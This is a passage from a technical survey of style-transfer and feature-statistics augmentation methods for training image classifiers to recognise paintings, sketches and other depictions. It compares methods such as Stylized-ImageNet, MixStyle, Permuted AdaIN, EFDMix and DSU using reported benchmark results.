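At α = 0, the network renders the photograph in its original style, leaving it mostly unchanged. Stylising each image took 2 milliseconds, which lengthened training by 6% in the main classification experiment.

Jackson and colleagues compared random style transfer with random changes in hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, using photographs of office objects from three sources (Amazon listings, a good camera and a webcam). They trained on two sources and tested on the third. Random styles did better by three to four percentage points in each case. The test included no artworks, but it suggests that the altered textures contribute something beyond the changes in colour.

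The extra information in stylised photographs comes from VGG, a network trained on photographs. The repainting network learned to preserve whatever a late layer of VGG responds to, so a classifier trained on the results learns to ignore the changes that VGG already ignores. If VGG does not respond to something that matters in drawings, the classifier is unlikely to learn it from stylised photographs.

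### Borrowing styles from the same batch

Networks train on small groups of images called batches. Chun and Park's StyleAugment uses the batch itself as the source of styles:

1. Take a batch of photographs and make a shuffled copy of it.
2. Pair each photograph with the one in the same position in the shuffled copy.
3. Restyle each photograph with AdaIN, using its partner as the style image.
4. Train on the original and restyled photographs together, and give each restyled photograph the label of its content.

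The styles change in every epoch, and there are no paintings to collect. According to Chun and Park, the pictures also look less damaged than SIN's because two photographs differ less than a photograph and a painting. One of their examples is a dog with the eye pattern of a butterfly's wings. The pairing is slightly wasteful because a random shuffle pairs, on average, one photograph per batch with itself.

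Chun and Park tested which parts of StyleAugment matter by measuring accuracy on photographs damaged by noise, blur and similar effects. On a nine-category version of ImageNet, StyleAugment raised this accuracy from 54.2% to 65.3%. When they replaced AdaIN with a method that transfers colour and lighting but preserves edges, accuracy was 57.0%. About three quarters of the gain disappeared, so prettier stylisation doesn't necessarily make better training images.

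*StyleMix* (Hong, Choi and Kim, 2021) also combines pairs of training images, but it mixes their labels as well. Its pseudocode uses AdaIN to make two hybrids, one with the content of image 1 and the style of image 2, and the other with the reverse. It then blends the features of the two originals and the two hybrids, and decodes the blend into a picture. Two random numbers, r_c and r_s, set the shares of content and style that come from image 1.

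Suppose image 1 shows a dog, image 2 shows a clock, r_c is 0.8 and r_s is 0.3. One possible blend is 20% unaltered dog, 60% dog in the clock's style, 10% clock in the dog's style and 10% unaltered clock. The dog then supplies 80% of the content (r_c) and 30% of the style (r_s). The label is a weighted average of those two shares. If content has a weight of 0.7, the picture is labelled 65% dog and 35% clock.

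This is nearly the opposite of SIN, where style never affects the label and so doesn't help the network predict it. In StyleMix, the network has to use style to predict the label exactly. That may not matter for reducing overfitting and the effect of adversarial attacks (tiny, deliberate changes to pixels that cause errors), which were Hong and colleagues' aims, but it looks like a disadvantage for recognising artworks. Chun and Park's results are consistent with this, as accuracy on damaged photographs fell from 65.3% to 62.0% when they mixed the labels in StyleAugment.

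A second version, StyleCutMix, pastes a rectangle from one image into the other and mixes the styles inside and outside it. One variant restyles less when the two classes look very different, to avoid garbled images.

### Distorting an image without a style

DeepAugment, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced alongside ImageNet-R, distorts photographs without using a style image. It passes each photograph through a network that normally outputs nearly the same picture. They used two such networks, one built to sharpen low-resolution images and one built to compress images. While the network processes the photograph, DeepAugment sets some of the network's weights to zero, flips their signs or rearranges them, and makes similar changes to the channels passed between layers. The resulting picture usually still shows the object, but with odd colours, smears and textures.

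Hendrycks and colleagues made one distorted copy of ImageNet with each network and trained on both copies together with the original images. The copies are fixed, as with SIN. The researchers processed the images one at a time in advance because sending a whole batch through an altered network would have given every image in it the same distortion.

Their variant Noise2Net avoids this. It uses a small network with random weights instead of learned ones, so no part of it is trained on paintings or photographs. It draws new weights for every batch and applies a different set of filters to each image in the batch. Both Noise2Net and ordinary DeepAugment helped on ImageNet-R about as much as style transfer did, so the benefit of training on stylised photographs may not depend on using painters' styles.

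### Which methods are still in use

The basic SIN recipe, AdaIN with Painter by Numbers, is still common in 2025 and 2026. Eisenhardt and colleagues' 2026 method stores several stylised copies of each image, then draws 80% of the training images from the stylised set and 20% from the originals. It also randomly changes the colours during training.

Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, stylise images during training. To save time, they calculate the AdaIN features of 1,000 paintings once and keep them in memory. Their training set includes artificial photographs from a diffusion model, and stylising these helped more than stylising the real ones. Stylising all the artificial images in one dataset worsened their score on a standard measure of realism from 2.5 to 52, where lower is better. Siedel and colleagues suspect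 that the artificial images have good shapes but slightly wrong textures, so replacing the textures does little harm. They measured accuracy on damaged photographs, not on art.

Other recent methods restyle only parts of an image. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Data Augmentation Through Random Style Replacement*, paste randomly chosen patches of the stylised version into the original. *Texture-Aware Strategies for Subregion Style Transfer Augmentation* (2026) argues that choosing patches at random is inefficient and proposes a more selective method. For networks that label every pixel, *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) divides each image into 4 to 32 irregular cells and stylises by cell. To limit AdaIN's loss of fine detail, one of its experiments enlarges the images to 1,440 pixels before stylisation and shrinks them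 to 480 afterwards, so that each position in the encoder's grid covers fewer than three pixels of the final picture.

AdaIN is also used to make test images. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) chose it over two other style-transfer methods to build datasets that measure how well recognisers perform when the style changes.

The other variants are harder to find in current work. Siedel and colleagues compare their method with DeepAugment, among others, but not with StyleAugment or StyleMix. They credit Jackson's group with varying the style during training, but take their own styles from actual paintings.

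## Mixing image styles inside the network

AdaIN restyles a photograph by turning it into feature channels, changing their statistics and decoding the result into a picture. A classifier already turns each training photograph into feature channels, so feature-space style mixing swaps or blends the statistics there, and the classifier carries on to a class score. This method needs no decoder or stored restyled copies of the dataset because it never produces a picture, and it needs no paintings because the other images in the training batch supply the styles.

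The idea works only if the classifier's own channel statistics carry style, as VGG's do. In *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) checked this with ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, trained on all four PACS domains. They took the mean and standard deviation of every channel after the first of the network's four blocks of layers, then plotted the images so that those with similar statistics sat close together. Photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches formed separate clusters. Statistics taken after the fourth block grouped the images by class instead.

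This makes sense because early channels respond to simple patterns and late ones to parts of objects. A pencil sketch of a dog and one of a house both consist of dark lines on white paper, so the averages of their early channels are similar. But the average of a late channel that responds to eyes is a strong clue to which object is in the picture.

### Permuted AdaIN

Nuriel, Benaim and Wolf (2020), in *Permuted AdaIN*, shuffle the batch to give each image a random partner, then replace the image's statistics with the partner's. If x is a channel of the image and y is the same channel of its partner, the new channel is AdaIN(x, y), with the partner in the role of the painting. The label stays the same. In pseudocode:

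```
after each convolution, during training only:
    with probability 0.01:
        shuffle the batch to give each image i a partner j
        for each image i and each channel:
            new xᵢ = AdaIN(xᵢ, xⱼ)
```

(The formula printed in the paper has the probability the wrong way round, so anyone who implements it literally will swap 99% of the time.)

After every convolution, the network makes a new draw with a 1% chance of a swap. ResNet-50 has about 50 convolutions, so roughly two batches in five go through at least one swap. The extra arithmetic is trivial, and training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet took 108 hours with or without the swaps.

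Nuriel and colleagues tested variants of the swap on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Accuracy rose from 76% to 78% when each swap used a new shuffle, but fell to 68% when every layer used the same one. Replacing the partner's statistics with random numbers lowered it to 57%, so the borrowed statistics apparently have to resemble those of real images.

On PACS, Permuted AdaIN raised ResNet-18's average accuracy from 79.7% to 82.5%. Accuracy rose most on sketches (70.2% to 75.1%), followed by paintings (77.9% to 81.7%). ResNet-50's average rose from 83.3% to 85.4%, but its accuracy on paintings fell from 86.2% to 85.8%. Nuriel and colleagues also tested the method on a network trained only on ImageNet's photographs. Its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, which has 50,000 sketch-like images of the same 1,000 classes, stayed very low, rising from 24.5% to 26.0%.

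They don't think the method works by reducing texture bias. When they tested how well a network's final features could identify 64 kinds of surface, accuracy was highest at the same 1% swap rate that was best for recognising objects. Shape bias hardly changed at that rate. They also turned some swapped features back into pictures, and found that an image took on its partner's overall colours but kept its fine detail. Swapping statistics inside a classifier may therefore teach it to ignore brightness, contrast and colour more than texture, in which case the method isn't simply a version of Stylized-ImageNet that needs less computation.

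### MixStyle

Zhou and colleagues' method, MixStyle, blends the two images' statistics instead of swapping them. A random weight λ between 0 and 1 sets how much of its own style the image keeps:

μ_mix = λ·μ(x) + (1 − λ)·μ(y)

σ_mix = λ·σ(x) + (1 − λ)·σ(y)

MixStyle(x, y) = σ_mix·(x − μ(x))/σ(x) + μ_mix

In pseudocode, with the settings for PACS:

```
after blocks 1, 2 and 3, during training only:
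    with probability 0.5:
        shuffle the batch to give each image i a partner j
        for each image i:
            draw λ from Beta(0.1, 0.1)
            for each channel:
                m = λ·mean(xᵢ) + (1 − λ)·mean(xⱼ)
                d = λ·deviation(xᵢ) + (1 − λ)·deviation(xⱼ)
                new xᵢ = d·(xᵢ − mean(xᵢ))/deviation(xᵢ) + m
```

The channel from the AdaIN example has the values 1, 3, 5 and 7, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.236. Its partner channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. With λ = 0.8, the blended mean is 0.8·4 + 0.2·10 = 5.2, and the blended standard deviation is 0.8·2.236 + 0.2·1 = 1.989. The channel's values become about 2.53, 4.31, 6.09 and 7.87. A full swap, as in Permuted AdaIN, would give 8.66, 9.55, 10.45 and 11.34.

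MixStyle's arithmetic is the same as AdaIN's at a stylisation strength of α = 1 − λ. To see this, write z for the standardised channel (x − μ(x))/σ(x), so that x = σ(x)·z + μ(x). Before the decoder, AdaIN at strength α produces

(1 − α)·x + α·AdaIN(x, y)

= (1 − α)·(σ(x)·z + μ(x)) + α·(σ(y)·z + μ(y))

= ((1 − α)·σ(x) + α·σ(y))·z + (1 − α)·μ(x) + α·μ(y)

Replacing α with 1 − λ turns this into σ_mix·z + μ_mix, which is the MixStyle formula. In the example, 0.8·1 + 0.2·8.66 is also 2.53.

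AdaIN does this arithmetic once, in a frozen network, whereas MixStyle does it at up to three depths in a network that is still being trained, so the features it restyles keep changing. MixStyle also produces no image to inspect, which makes it harder to tell whether a label still fits.

The pseudocode draws λ from Beta(0.1, 0.1), a distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1 that puts most of its weight near the two ends. About two draws in five fall below 0.1, which gives the image nearly all of its partner's style. Another two in five exceed 0.9 and leave the image almost unchanged. Values in between, such as the λ of 0.8 in the example, are rarer. The choice of distribution doesn't seem to matter much. Average accuracy on PACS was 82.8% with Beta(0.1, 0.1), 81.7% with Beta(0.4, 0.4), which has more weight in the middle, and 82.1% when the style was always replaced completely.

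During backpropagation, MixStyle treats every mean and standard deviation as a constant so that training can't cancel out the mixing, while Permuted AdaIN does this only for the partner image's statistics. When Nuriel and colleagues also treated the image's own statistics as constants, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 75%, slightly below that of the unmodified network.

### MixStyle on PACS and Office-Home

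Zhou and colleagues tried two ways of pairing images. One shuffles the whole batch, so a painting may be paired with a photograph or another painting. The other uses the domain labels to pair each image with one from a different domain. The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy on each PACS domain after training on the other three.

| | Paintings | Cartoons | Photographs | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
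| Plain training | 77.0% | 75.9% | 96.0% | 69.2% | 79.5% |
| MixStyle, random partners | 82.3% | 79.0% | 96.3% | 73.8% | 82.8% |
| MixStyle, partners from another domain | 84.1% | 78.8% | 96.1% | 75.9% | 83.7% |

Two other ways of combining images did worse than plain training. Mixup, which overlays two images and mixes their labels, averaged 78.5%, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, averaged 76.8%. The gain therefore seems to come specifically from mixing style.

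Random partners do nearly as well as partners from another domain, which is convenient because most datasets have no domain labels. This isn't very surprising, because with three training domains of similar size, a random partner comes from a different domain about two times in three. When Zhou and colleagues filled each batch from a single domain, so that every partner came from the same domain, the average was only 80.4%. Somavarapu and colleagues, who repainted the images instead of mixing styles inside the network, similarly found that styles from an image's own domain helped, but less than more varied ones.

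The results on Office-Home are weaker. With random partners, accuracy on clip art rose from 49.4% to 53.4%, but accuracy on the Art domain fell from 58.9% to 58.7%, and the other two domains didn't improve either. In a follow-up paper, *MixStyle Neural Networks for Domain Generalization and Adaptation* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021), the same group suggests that Office-Home's domains differ more in viewpoint than in style. Mixing channel statistics can't imitate a change of viewpoint.

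### What happens in the late layers

MixStyle's results depend heavily on where in the network it is applied. Zhou and colleagues tried it at several combinations of ResNet-18's four blocks, again pairing images at random.

| MixStyle after | Average accuracy on PACS |
|---|---|
| No block | 79.5% |
| Block 1 | 80.1% |
| Blocks 1 and 2 | 81.6% |
| Blocks 2 and 3 | 81.7% |
| Blocks 1, 2 and 3 | 82.8% |
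| Blocks 1 and 4 | 76.3% |
| All four blocks | 75.6% |

Including block 4 makes the network worse than plain training, because a ResNet's final layer receives only the average of each channel, and mixing after block 4 replaces those averages. If a dog image's partner is a guitar image and λ is close to 0, the final layer receives the guitar's averages with the label "dog", and it can't learn to recognise dogs from those.

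The best setting also varies between tasks. For matching photographs of the same person from different cameras, mixing after blocks 1 and 2 worked better than also mixing after block 3. Zhou and colleagues admit it is unclear how to choose the layers for a new task.

On CIFAR-100, Permuted AdaIN helped most when applied in the last two blocks, which seems to contradict this. But it swaps so rarely that few images reach the final layer with another image's averages, and CIFAR-100 contains only ordinary photographs, so the test didn't measure how well the network copes with a new style.

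### Compared with repainting the pictures

Zhou and colleagues' follow-up paper comes closest to a direct comparison with image-space stylisation. The networks had only five or ten labelled images per class from each training domain, and the rest of the training images were unlabelled. StyleMatch applies style transfer to the images. The MixStyle version mixes the statistics of labelled and unlabelled images, and uses the network's confident predictions as labels for the unlabelled ones.

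| PACS | Paintings | Cartoons | Photographs | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleMatch, 10 labels | 79.4% | 73.8% | 90.0% | 78.4% | 80.4% |
| MixStyle, 10 labels | 83.9% | 75.4% | 92.5% | 73.1% | 81.2% |
| StyleMatch, 5 labels | 78.5% | 74.4% | 89.3% | 79.1% | 80.3% |
| MixStyle, 5 labels | 80.9% | 73.2% | 90.5% | 70.7% | 78.8% |

The averages are close, but MixStyle did better on paintings and StyleMatch did much better on sketches. The same training without MixStyle scored 73.8% on sketches with ten labels, so MixStyle added nothing there. StyleMatch may do better on sketches because repainting disturbs texture and contours in a way that mixing statistics doesn't, which would fit Nuriel and colleagues' findings. However, StyleMatch also uses a different final classifier, with some randomness built in, so the comparison isn't equal and the gap on sketches may have nothing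 to do with style. On Office-Home, StyleMatch was ahead by 0.4 points with ten labels and 1.0 with five.

If the two approaches are about equally accurate, mixing inside the network is preferable because it needs less computation. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues), a 2026 review of methods for object detection, lists this as an advantage of working on features, along with less damage to the content, since no decoder has to redraw it.

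### Matching more than two numbers

Two channels can have the same mean and standard deviation and still look quite different. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Exact Feature Distribution Matching for Arbitrary Style Transfer and Domain Generalization*, therefore match the partner's whole set of values. Their method, EFDMix, sorts the values of both channels and blends them rank by rank:

new value at rank k = λ·(kth smallest value of x) + (1 − λ)·(kth smallest value of y)

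Each new value then goes back to the position that the old value of that rank had in x, so the layout survives.

Suppose the partner's four values are 9.42, 9.42, 9.42 and 11.73. This lopsided channel still has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, so MixStyle would give the same result as before. With λ = 0.8, EFDMix gives 2.68, 4.28, 5.88 and 7.95. The top value is now further from the rest, as it is in the partner. Sorting adds very little time. Style transfer by this kind of matching took 3.9 milliseconds for a picture 512 pixels square, compared with 3.8 for AdaIN.

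Zhang and colleagues reran MixStyle alongside their own method, EFDMix. When they mixed the styles of images from different domains, ResNet-18 averaged 82.9% with MixStyle and 83.9% with EFDMix. The MixStyle result was 0.8 points below the 83.7% that Zhou and colleagues had reported, so a one-point difference between these methods is weak evidence that one is better.

They also trained on one PACS domain at a time and tested on the other three. Training on photographs alone comes closest to the cross-depiction problem, and the table gives the average accuracy on paintings, cartoons and sketches for that case.

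| Trained on photographs only | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 34.0% | 38.0% |
| MixStyle | 41.2% | 46.0% |
| EFDMix | 42.5% | 48.0% |

The gain of seven to ten points is substantial, and it came entirely from mixing photographs with other photographs. But the networks still misclassified more than half of the artworks, even though there were only seven classes.

The gains on PACS also depend on how well the researchers train the plain network. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiments with three training domains, EFDMix beat plain training by 4.4 points. When they followed DomainBed, a standard evaluation procedure with a stronger plain baseline, EFDMix reached 87.9%, and its advantage shrank to 1.2 points. Some of the improvement in the other tables may also reflect weak baselines.

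### Styles from outside the batch

Blending two images can only produce statistics that lie between theirs. If the channel means are 4 and 10, MixStyle always gives a mean from 4 to 10. Li, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, object to this restriction, since an unfamiliar kind of picture may lie well outside that range. Their method, DSU, has no partners. It adds random noise to each image's own statistics:

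new mean = μ(x) + ε₁·Σ_μ

new deviation = σ(x) + ε₂·Σ_σ

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are drawn from a standard normal distribution. Σ_μ measures how much the channel's mean varies across the batch, and Σ_σ does the same for its standard deviation. In a batch of two images with means of 4 and 10, Σ_μ is 3. A draw of −1 would move the first image's mean from 4 to 1, away from the second image's mean, which MixStyle cannot do.

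DSU raised ResNet-18's average on PACS from 79.0% to 84.1%, with gains of about nine points on both paintings and sketches. But when Li and colleagues used the same fixed amount of noise for every channel, accuracy fell to 76.9%, below plain training. So DSU can create styles outside the batch, but it still needs the batch to estimate how much each channel varies.

Unlike MixStyle, DSU worked best when applied throughout the network, including after the last block. This is probably because its noise is centred on the image's own statistics. The noise blurs the averages that the final layer receives, but doesn't replace the averages from a dog image with those from a guitar image.

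Another approach is to look for styles that the network finds difficult. Kim and Han (2023), in *Randomized Adversarial Style Perturbations for Domain Generalization*, pick a wrong class at random for each image, then change the image's statistics in small steps that make the network favour that class. With L as the loss for the wrong class, which falls as the network comes to favour it, each step is

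μ ← μ − ε·‖μ₀‖·sign(∂L/∂μ)

and σ changes in the same way. The sign says whether raising each mean would increase or reduce the loss. The step size ε is small, and ‖μ₀‖ scales it to the size of the original means. The search stops after five steps, or earlier if the network's confidence in the correct class drops below 80%, which is meant to keep the styles plausible. To protect what the network has learned from the original images, Kim and Han also mix some of each image's unaltered content back into the restyled features.

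They tested this on DomainNet, training on five of its six domains and testing on the other. With ResNet-50, accuracy rose from 51.0% to 55.2% on paintings and from 47.8% to 53.8% on sketches, but fell slightly on photographs. However, in the same table, SWAD, which averages the network's weights during training and doesn't alter style, also improved on the baseline, reaching 53.5% on paintings and 55.5% on sketches. *Adversarial Style Augmentation for Domain Generalized Urban-Scene Segmentation* (2022) also searches for difficult styles, mainly for street scenes, and reports state-of-the-art accuracy for its time after training on a single PACS domain.

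Borrowed styles should help least when the network trains on a single domain. Hofmeijer and colleagues report Fan and colleagues' objection that Permuted AdaIN and DSU both rely on differences between the training images, so they can't add much variety if those images are all alike. Fan's group instead multiplied each statistic by a random factor around 1, and found that this worked significantly better for object detection. The photograph-only results above suggest that the objection is right in principle but easy to overstate, since photographs differ a good deal in colour, lighting and contrast.

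Unlabelled images can also supply styles. In their follow-up paper, Zhou and colleagues added unlabelled images from the PACS test domain, which makes the task easier. Compared with the same training without mixing, mixing styles with these images raised accuracy on sketches from 80.2% to 88.9% but made no real difference on paintings (90.7% and 90.8%).

### More than one style in an image

All of these methods calculate one mean and one standard deviation per channel for the whole image. That is reasonable for a PACS picture with one large object, but not for a picture of several different things. *Label-Decoupled Style Augmentation for Domain Generalization in Multi-Label Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (Almouradi and Aptoula, 2026) gives the example of an aerial photograph of a harbour. Swapping its statistics with those of another image can give the ships the dark, even look of open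 water.

The method estimates which parts of the image belong to each label and calculates separate statistics for ships, water and pavement. It then mixes the statistics for ships only with those for ships from another collection, and draws a new mixing weight λ for each label. It also stores recent styles, so the two styles it mixes don't have to come from the same batch.

The models were trained on two collections of aerial photographs and tested on a third, in all three combinations. The average score was 66.5% with plain training, 69.5% with MixStyle and 71.0% with the per-label version of MixStyle. The best variant, based on EFDMix, reached 71.5%. Repeated runs often differed by two to five points, so the averages alone aren't decisive. The results for ships, a rare label, fit the argument better. In one combination, ordinary MixStyle lowered the score for ships from 32% to 27%, while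 the per-label version raised it to 43%. Removing the memory of styles lowered the score by only 0.3 points in the one combination where this was tested.

*A Simple Recipe for Language-guided Domain Generalized Segmentation* (2023) uses a simpler form of style mixing for networks that label every pixel. It divides the features into a grid and mixes each cell with a stored style for the class that covers most of that cell. The paper did not use artworks, but a painting with several figures in a landscape poses the same problem of multiple classes in one image.

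### Transformers

Most of the evidence above comes from CNNs. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and lets the tokens exchange information in every layer. A recipe tuned on ResNet blocks therefore may not transfer unchanged.

*TFS-ViT* (2023) adapts the idea by replacing only a random subset of tokens with restyled versions at several layers, so a single image can contain both restyled and original patches. It draws the mixing weights from the same Beta(0.1, 0.1) distribution as MixStyle. One extra setting controls the share of tokens to replace.

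## Which styles to use, and how often to apply them

Stylized-ImageNet takes its styles from paintings, while Permuted AdaIN and MixStyle take theirs from other training images, which may all be photographs. Both approaches can help, so it isn't obvious that paintings matter. It is also unclear how many styles a training set needs, or how many of its images should be restyled.

### Do the styles have to come from paintings?

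Lin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on photographs plus one stylised copy of each. The styles came from paintings for some networks and from other photographs in the training set for others. On the large Materials dataset, photograph styles worked as well as painting styles and sometimes better. Lin and colleagues conclude that paintings aren't necessary when there are enough photographs to take styles from.

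They argue that the style image mainly needs to differ from the photograph it restyles. To test this, they took each photograph's style only from another photograph of the same class, and the gains generally shrank. This makes sense for AdaIN, which changes a photograph only as far as its channel statistics differ from those of the style image. On PACS, the average Gram-matrix distance between a photograph and its AdaIN copy was 1.58 with painting styles, 1.28 with photograph styles and 1.16 with same-class photograph styles. TPFR was the exception and did about as well with same-class styles. It learned to produce pictures that a second network couldn't distinguish from real paintings, so it may add painterly features whatever the style image is.

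However, Lin and colleagues measured these gains on photographs with noise, blur and similar damage, not on artworks. For real artworks, the best evidence comes from Somavarapu and colleagues. Their ResNet-18 classified 84.6% of PACS paintings correctly when the styles came from Painter by Numbers, and 83.3% when they came only from PACS photographs. The first figure varied by about 1.2 points between runs, so painting styles had little or no advantage. On Office-Home, painting styles and styles from the training images gave results within a point of each other on Art and Clipart.

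The pictures used to train AdaIN's decoder don't seem to matter much either. When Cappio Borlino and colleagues trained AdaIN on the PACS training domains alone, an AlexNet classifier averaged 77.3% on PACS, compared with 78.1% with the usual AdaIN network, which is trained on a large photograph collection and WikiArt paintings. Both figures varied by about a point between runs.

### Styles that resemble the test pictures

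The choice of styles matters more for sketches. Somavarapu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on PACS photographs, paintings and cartoons, and varied which of these domains supplied the styles.

| Source of styles | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Photographs and cartoons | 80.7% |
| Paintings and cartoons | 80.3% |
| All three | 79.9% |
| Cartoons | 79.6% |
| Paintings and photographs | 75.4% |
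| Paintings | 74.5% |
| Photographs | 74.0% |

Accuracy was about 80% whenever cartoons supplied styles, and 74% to 75% when they didn't. All seven networks trained on the cartoons themselves, so the gain apparently came from repainting other pictures in cartoon styles. Cartoons often have flat areas and dark outlines, so the repainting probably made the photographs and paintings look a little more like sketches.

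When paintings were the test domain, photographs were the most useful source of styles. Accuracy was 82% to 83% with photograph styles and 78% to 80% without them. Thomas and Kovashka (2018), in *Artistic Object Recognition by Unsupervised Style Adaptation*, note that paintings are closer to photographs than cartoons and sketches are, so here too the best styles came from the domain most like the test pictures. When cartoons were the test domain, the source hardly mattered, and all seven choices gave accuracies between 77.6% and 78.9%.

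The results for sketches and paintings suggest that stylisation helps partly by making the training images look more like the test images. If it only taught a network to ignore style in general, the choice of training styles shouldn't matter much. A PACS score may therefore overstate how well the method would work on art unlike any of the available styles.

Using all the other domains as styles came within a point of the best choice for each of the four test domains, so there is little need to guess the best source. A large, varied collection can also make up for a poor match. Painter by Numbers styles gave 78.9% on sketches, compared with 74.5% for the PACS paintings alone, perhaps because the larger collection includes some pictures flat or linear enough to resemble sketches.

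Thomas and Kovashka took their styles from the test domain itself. This makes the task domain adaptation, which is easier than domain generalisation because the learner gets some unlabelled test-domain pictures in advance. They sorted these pictures into ten groups with similar Gram matrices and used the most typical picture from each group as a style image. They then trained AlexNet on PACS photographs and copies of them in those ten styles. Accuracy was 65% on sketches and 49% on cartoons, compared with 57% and 43% when the ten styles were picked at random from the same domain. So covering the range of styles within a domain helps, even when every style comes from the test domain.

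Diffusion models have a similar limitation. Even when Li and colleagues named the test domain in their prompts, the gains were limited on quickdraw, a DomainNet domain of very simple line drawings. They suggest that the generator is better at paintings, clip art and sketches, and can't produce images close enough to these drawings.

Outside art, though, painting styles have worked better than styles that resemble the test images. When Eisenhardt and colleagues trained on street scenes from a computer game, styles from 10,000 paintings gave better results than styles from real street photographs, even though those photographs came from the collections used for testing. *Learning domain-agnostic visual representation for computational pathology using medically-irrelevant style transfer augmentation* (2021) reports a similar result for tissue images. The score was 0.876 with painting styles,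 0.867 with styles from ordinary photographs and 0.822 with styles from other tissue images, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

These results may not conflict with those for sketches. Street scenes from a game already look fairly similar to real ones, so using a real street photograph as the style image doesn't change them much. Photographs and pencil sketches differ far more, and random variation may not cover that difference unless some of the styles are sketch-like.

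### How many styles

Before Eisenhardt and colleagues' 2026 study, some researchers had used as few as 8 or 15 style images. Eisenhardt's group compared 15 paintings with 10,000, using ResNet-18 and one stylised copy of each street scene. The larger pool gave clearly better results. Enlarging the pool also helped more than making three copies of each scene with the same 15 styles. With only 15 styles, stylisation was no better than random changes in brightness, contrast and colour, which require almost no computation, so stylising with a small pool is hardly worthwhile.

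They also tested whether simple or complex paintings work better as styles, since an earlier study with a small pool had suggested that complexity matters. They sorted paintings into three levels of complexity by how much of each picture is smooth, and took 10,000 from each level. The average overlap between predicted and true regions was 32.1%, 32.2% and 32.2% for the three levels, and 32.5% for an unsorted pool. In a pool this large, the effects of individual paintings probably average out.

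Their full recipe, StyleMixDG, adds extra stylised copies, an 80:20 mix with the originals and random colour changes. The table shows the results as they added these parts to ResNet-18.

| Training images | Average overlap on real streets |
|---|---|
| Original game images only | 23.1% |
| One stylised copy each, from 10,000 styles | 32.5% |
| The same, with random colour changes | 32.9% |
| The same stylised copies, mixed with originals | 33.0% |
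| Several stylised copies, mixed with originals | 33.8% |
| Full StyleMixDG | 34.4% |

The first step added 9.3 points, and the other parts together added 1.9. Colour changes and mixing in originals each added about half a point, similar to the variation between runs, so it is hard to be sure that each one matters.

StyleMixDG also helped a vision transformer, raising its average overlap from 35.1% to 40.0%, while random colour changes alone gave 36.5%. But it has only been tested on street scenes, with training images from one computer game. Classes such as roads, buildings and sky have much the same layout in every street scene. A painter can put a horse almost anywhere, in almost any pose, so the large gain from 10,000 styles may not carry over to art. Even in street scenes, some classes didn't benefit. With ResNet-50, the overlap for trains, a rare class, fell from 3.5% to 2.8%.

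### How often to stylise, and how strongly

Somavarapu and colleagues also varied the stylisation probability p on PACS, using ResNet-18.

| p | Photographs | Paintings | Cartoons | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 96.1% | 84.0% | 77.6% | 79.7% | 84.3% |
| 0.50 | 95.6% | 83.4% | 77.1% | 80.4% | 84.1% |
| 0.75 | 95.2% | 83.1% | 75.2% | 79.9% | 83.4% |
| 1.00 | 94.7% | 82.8% | 72.1% | 75.4% | 81.3% |

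Average accuracy barely changes between p = 0.25 and p = 0.5, and the paper's main experiments, at p = 0.1, averaged 84.6%. Accuracy falls at high values of p, especially on cartoons and sketches. At p = 1 the network trains only on images that have passed through AdaIN's decoder, which adds smears and artefacts, so it may handle clean cartoons and sketches poorly.

Cappio Borlino and colleagues nevertheless used p = 0.9 on PACS with the same kind of network, and averaged 84.3%. This may have worked partly because they trained for much longer, which still gave the network plenty of original images. Their 30,000 training steps, with 96 images in each, went through the PACS training images roughly 400 times, so each image appeared in its original form about 40 times. In Somavarapu's 80 epochs at p = 0.1, each image did so 72 times.

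They also took their styles from different sources. Cappio Borlino's group took each style from a random image in the same batch, so about a third of the restyled images got a style from their own domain, which usually changes them less. A higher p partly makes up for this.

On Office-Home, the same group used p = 0.1. They don't explain the choice, but there are good reasons for a lower value. Office-Home has 65 classes instead of seven, so a network probably needs more fine detail to tell them apart, and AdaIN tends to lose that detail. Zhou and colleagues also suggest that Office-Home's domains differ more in viewpoint than in style, which would leave less for stylisation to fix. On VLCS, where all four domains are photographs, Cappio Borlino's group used p = 0.75 and got no improvement.

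The best share of images to stylise varies by task. On the tissue images in *Stylizing ViT*, any share from about a third upwards worked about equally well. On CIFAR-100, Siedel and colleagues found that the best probability of stylising artificial images was 0.4 to 0.5. When they trained only on artificial images for another dataset, stylising every image gave the highest accuracy on damaged photographs.

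The best stylisation strength α varies too. On PACS, Cappio Borlino and colleagues generally got their best results at full strength (α = 1), whatever the value of p. Weak stylisation changed the images too little to add useful variety. Jackson and colleagues found that α = 0.5 worked best on a small collection of ordinary photographs, with two unaltered images for every restyled one. Their α blends style embeddings instead of image features, so the two scales aren't identical, but weaker stylisation makes sense when the test pictures are photographs too. Siedel's group drew α at random between 0.1 and 1 for each image, which worked best in their tests on damaged photographs.

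### Choosing settings without test images

If p is chosen by training a network with each of several values and keeping the value that scores highest on the test artworks, that score will be too high. Suppose five values of p are equally good, and chance shifts each measured score by about a point (one standard deviation). The best of the five scores will then be about 1.2 points too high on average. The chosen value may also suit the test artworks better than others, and someone building a recogniser for unfamiliar art wouldn't have known to pick it.

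Somavarapu and colleagues' results show how large this effect can be. They normally used validation images from the training domains to choose which version of a network to keep from a training run. They also reported the highest test accuracy reached at any point during training, as some rival studies had done. Without any improvement to the method, this raised ResNet-18's PACS average from 84.6% to 85.3% with painting styles and from 84.6% to 85.7% with styles from other training domains, while AlexNet gained about two points. These increases are about as large as the difference between p = 0.25 and p = 0.75.

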